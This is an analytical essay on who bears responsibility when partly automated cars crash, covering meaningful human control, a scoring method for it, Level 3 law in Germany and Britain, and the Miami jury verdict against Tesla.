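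Better software could also make monitoring harder to sustain, if drivers relax faster than the system improves. A commuter who uses a door-to-door system every day would lose the practice driving on local roads that people with motorway-only systems still get, but would have to take over without warning when the system makes a mistake.

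## Who should answer for a task the driver could not perform?

A Level 2 driver has to take over without warning and usually gets the blame for failing to. This seems fair if the driver was typing a message, but less so if the driver was watching the road and, like some of Volvo's test drivers, was still waiting for the car to brake. Philosophers use the phrase "ought implies can", meaning that nobody deserves blame for failing to do something they couldn't have done. If a design requires more than drivers can do, somebody else should bear part of the responsibility.

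In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) say that people need control over a system, and knowledge of both the system and their own role in it, before others can hold them responsible. A manufacturer can assign responsibility in a manual without providing either. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, clearly lacked the necessary knowledge, because they did not know that the automatic control system involved was installed. Level 2 drivers at least know that they have the system, so their case is harder to judge.

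### Tracking and tracing

The Delft researchers apply the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means that people should remain in control of a system, and answerable for it, even when they are not operating it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this idea into two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

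Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who is hurrying home and would ignore a stop sign. An automated car should stop anyway, following the reasons of lawmakers and other road users rather than the driver's. The theory does not settle whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard that as a question for society.

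Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and recognise that they may have to answer for it. The San Antonio Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. An owner who doesn't know about this cut-off can't meet the condition, even if they are willing to accept blame. An engineer who knows about it meets the condition only if they also accept some responsibility for the crashes that may follow.

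Heikoop and colleagues conclude that current levels of automation fail the tracking condition, Level 3 most clearly, because the system requires more of drivers than they "can intend, let alone perform". They argue that to satisfy tracing, responsibility must shift from the driver as the driving task does. They suggest that designers, or possibly control-room operators, are better candidates for that responsibility than drivers.

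The first conclusion doesn't quite follow. Tracking concerns whether the car responds to people's reasons, but the researchers' complaint is that people can't meet the car's demands. That problem of ability belongs under tracing. A Level 3 car that stops safely when its driver doesn't respond is arguably tracking the driver's reasons rather well, since the driver presumably wants to avoid a crash. The argument for moving responsibility to designers is better, but it relies on a loss of ability that the behaviour count did not measure.

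Calvert and Mecacci (2020) apply both conditions to three crashes: the Tesla that hit a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016, the Uber test car in Tempe, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. All three cars failed the tracking condition because none braked adequately for an obstacle that anyone would have wanted it to avoid. The drivers failed one half of the tracing condition because, in the researchers' view, people can't monitor as well as the role demands. The designers failed the other half because they knew their systems' limits but used disclaimers to protect themselves. The researchers call this a gap in control.

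Tracking is too easy to fail if it is judged by the outcome. Nobody wants a crash, so almost any crash would count as a failure, including one that no driver or machine could have prevented. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that people driving by hand might not have prevented these crashes either. The finding about tracing is more useful because it doesn't depend on the outcome. The mismatch between those who know the limits and those who accept the blame also exists on every uneventful trip.

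### Scoring a Level 2 takeover

The Delft team developed an assessment of tracing called the evaluation cascade. Assessors score each person involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects. They then take the highest score anyone received on each aspect, and the lowest of those four is the final score. In an example with a car that could be driven manually or automatically, the highest scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2.

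The method can be tried on minute 15 of the earlier trip. Suppose that the Level 2 driver believes the car detects debris, waits for it to avoid the strip of tyre, then grabs the wheel too late and hits a car in the next lane. The engineers knew that the system often misses debris, but think of supervision as the driver's job. (The scores are invented.)

| Aspect | Driver | Engineers | Highest | Score so far |
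|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the car | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Is involved in controlling it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands the system and can use it | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Understands their own moral responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The final score of 4 out of 5 is far too high, because tracing requires one person who both has the understanding and accepts responsibility. Here the engineers have the understanding and the driver accepts responsibility, but nobody does both. To test for this, assessors should take each person's lower score on the last two aspects, then use the highest of those scores. The driver and the engineers both get 1, so the result is 1 out of 5.

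The two calculations differ only in their order. If *s* is a person's score on an aspect, the cascade computes the minimum over aspects of the maximum over people, while the definition needs the maximum over people of the minimum over aspects:

max<sub>people</sub> min<sub>aspects</sub> *s* ≤ min<sub>aspects</sub> max<sub>people</sub> *s*

The cascade can therefore make a system look better than it is, but never worse. The error is largest when one party has the knowledge and another gets the blame, which is the situation the method is supposed to detect.

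Even a corrected score wouldn't show how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio's team leave that question outside the theory. Suryana, in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, predicts that nobody will ever hear "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Leaving the threshold open is sensible for a design goal, but a court has to decide who pays.

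### Foreseeable failures

Lawyers use a different argument to hold the designer responsible. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Tesla said that liability depends on a broken promise and that it had not broken one, because Huang knew that Autopilot was imperfect and the car had warned him to pay attention.

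Canellas and Haga reject this defence. They cite a legal test under which a designer can be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer had not taken. They argue that the research on monitoring made a crash caused by inattention foreseeable. They compare the driver to a person working with one partner who has the only copy of the instructions. The partner may stop at any moment, and the person must then finish the job at once and take all the blame for any failure.

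The argument shows that a manufacturer should foresee inattention, but not that it is liable for every inattentive driver. A court would also need to know which precaution was missing, such as a camera that checks the driver's eyes, and whether it would have prevented the crash. The vigilance research supports the general link between automation and inattention better than it supports any particular remedy. Comparing the driver and the automation to a team also leaves out that the driver chose to use the automation and can turn it off at any time. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, so no jury decided the question in his case.

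The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes why drivers nevertheless tend to get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Research cited by Suryana and colleagues suggests that this happens with partly automated cars, where people often blame drivers disproportionately even when the system left them little chance to respond.

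After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had designed both the car and the job, but the driver could have put her phone away. The case is often presented as an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but that idea fits better where the person was trying to supervise and still failed.

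### What the law requires

At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver and is liable for careless driving much as in any other car. An injured person may also sue the manufacturer over a defective product or misleading marketing, but that doesn't end the driver's own duty. At Level 3, Germany and Britain have chosen different rules.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 in Germany | Level 3 under Britain's 2024 Act |
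|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role of the person | Driver | Driver | "User-in-charge" |
| Must watch the road? | Yes | No | No |
| Must respond to | Anything that requires it | A takeover request, or obvious signs that the system is outside its limits | A takeover request |
| Can be prosecuted for how the system drives? | Yes | Only if they breached their own duties | No, with some exceptions |

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who switches on a Level 3 system remains the driver but may turn away from the traffic, provided they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over "without undue delay", which in German law means without culpable delay, when the system asks them to or when they should recognise from obvious circumstances that it can no longer be used as intended. A court can therefore consider what this driver could reasonably have done, which allows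 it to apply the principle that "ought implies can", but the law gives drivers no fixed number of seconds to rely on.

Victims in Germany don't have to wait for that judgement. The keeper of the car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper was not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver can escape personal liability by showing that they were not to blame.

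Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene, which rules out Level 2. When a car meets this test, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A company must take responsibility for the system and can face penalties if it breaks the rules. The user must still be fit to drive and must respond to a takeover request. The system must give the user enough time to respond and deal safely with a user who doesn't. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car misleadingly as self-driving.

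The immunity ends when the time allowed by the request runs out. Under British law, a person who had not responded would then be responsible again, even while the car was still driving itself to a stop. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence, and a safe stop may not involve one. But the rule treats anyone who has had enough time, by the regulator's standard, as able to respond. It is fair only if regulators base that standard on slow drivers rather than average ones.

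None of this protects drivers of private cars in Britain yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on secondary rules, including the safety principles regulators will use to judge the cars. The government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

### How a jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

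In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The award against Tesla was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). At trial it had also stressed that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that defects contributed and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn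 the verdict, and no ruling seems to have followed yet.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that limit depends on which compensation the court counts. Tesla's own share is $43 million, and three times that is about $129 million, well below the $200 million awarded in punitive damages. But if that share is 33% of the total, the total is about $130 million, and three times that is about $390 million, so the limit would not reduce the award.

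Dividing the fault is reasonable here because it treats the driver's lapse and the manufacturer's design as separate causes. But it offers little guidance on drivers who are doing their best, because McGee could have left the phone on the floor or stopped the car. A better test case would be a driver who was watching the road with both hands on the wheel and believed for a second too long that the car would brake.

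### Would drivers take less care without the duty?

A trade association of manufacturers told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This concern has a serious argument behind it, since some drivers would take less care if they had no duty to supervise, and no camera catches everything. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability gives manufacturers a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome, but their arguments are compatible because the law can hold drivers and manufacturers responsible at the same time, as the Miami jury did.

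Legal pressure helps only with things a person can change. Drivers differ in how much they could have done about each kind of failure.

| What went wrong | Could the driver have done otherwise? | What could the manufacturer have done? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was typing, drunk or defeating the sensors | Yes | Detect it and refuse to continue |
| The driver missed a rare hazard after watching for a long time | Partly, by taking a break or driving manually | Monitor the driver's eyes, or give the driver more to do |
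| The driver saw the hazard but expected the car to brake | Doubtful, since trained people made this mistake | Make the limit obvious, or remove it |
| The driver didn't know about a limit missing from the manual | No | Disclose it |
| A Level 3 driver needed twelve seconds and had ten | Often not | Make the car stop safely |

In the first row, it makes sense to keep the driver's duty, and meaningful human control gives no reason to drop it. In the lower rows, the threat of prosecution can do little, because a driver who misses a stationary lorry already risks injury or death, and a possible fine adds little to that.

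Defenders of the driver's duty can reply that drivers choose to switch the system on. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them for drinking before they drove. Similarly, a Level 2 driver who can't stay attentive for an hour could have driven by hand. This reply works only if the driver knew, or should have known, the risk. Everyone learns that alcohol impairs driving, but few owners learn how easily a smooth drive can mislead them about what the car will do, and advertising may make this worse.

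A clear warning could supply that knowledge. Tesla, for example, told early users of Full Self-Driving Beta that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Someone who reads this and goes ahead has accepted some of the risk. But accepting a duty doesn't make a person able to perform it, as the crashes among Volvo's classroom-trained drivers showed. A warning therefore justifies holding drivers to what informed people can usually do, such as keeping their eyes on the road, but it does little to excuse a design that fails even when drivers meet that standard.

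The driver's consent also can't bind anyone outside the car, and Benavides Leon had not consented to anything. At most, a warning can affect how the driver and the manufacturer divide the damages for her death. It gives neither of them a defence against her family's claims.

Victims can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) mentions liability without fault as one possible answer to responsibility gaps, along with the view that society could accept some gaps, as it does when a bridge collapses unpredictably. Accepting the gap is hard to defend for Level 2, where the failures are predictable. Liability without fault gets victims paid quickly, but nobody may have a reason to improve the design unless insurers can recover the money from manufacturers. Britain has such a rule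 in a 2018 Act, under which the insurer pays first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The rule applies only when a car is legally driving itself, so someone injured by a Level 2 car still has to prove a claim against the driver or the manufacturer.
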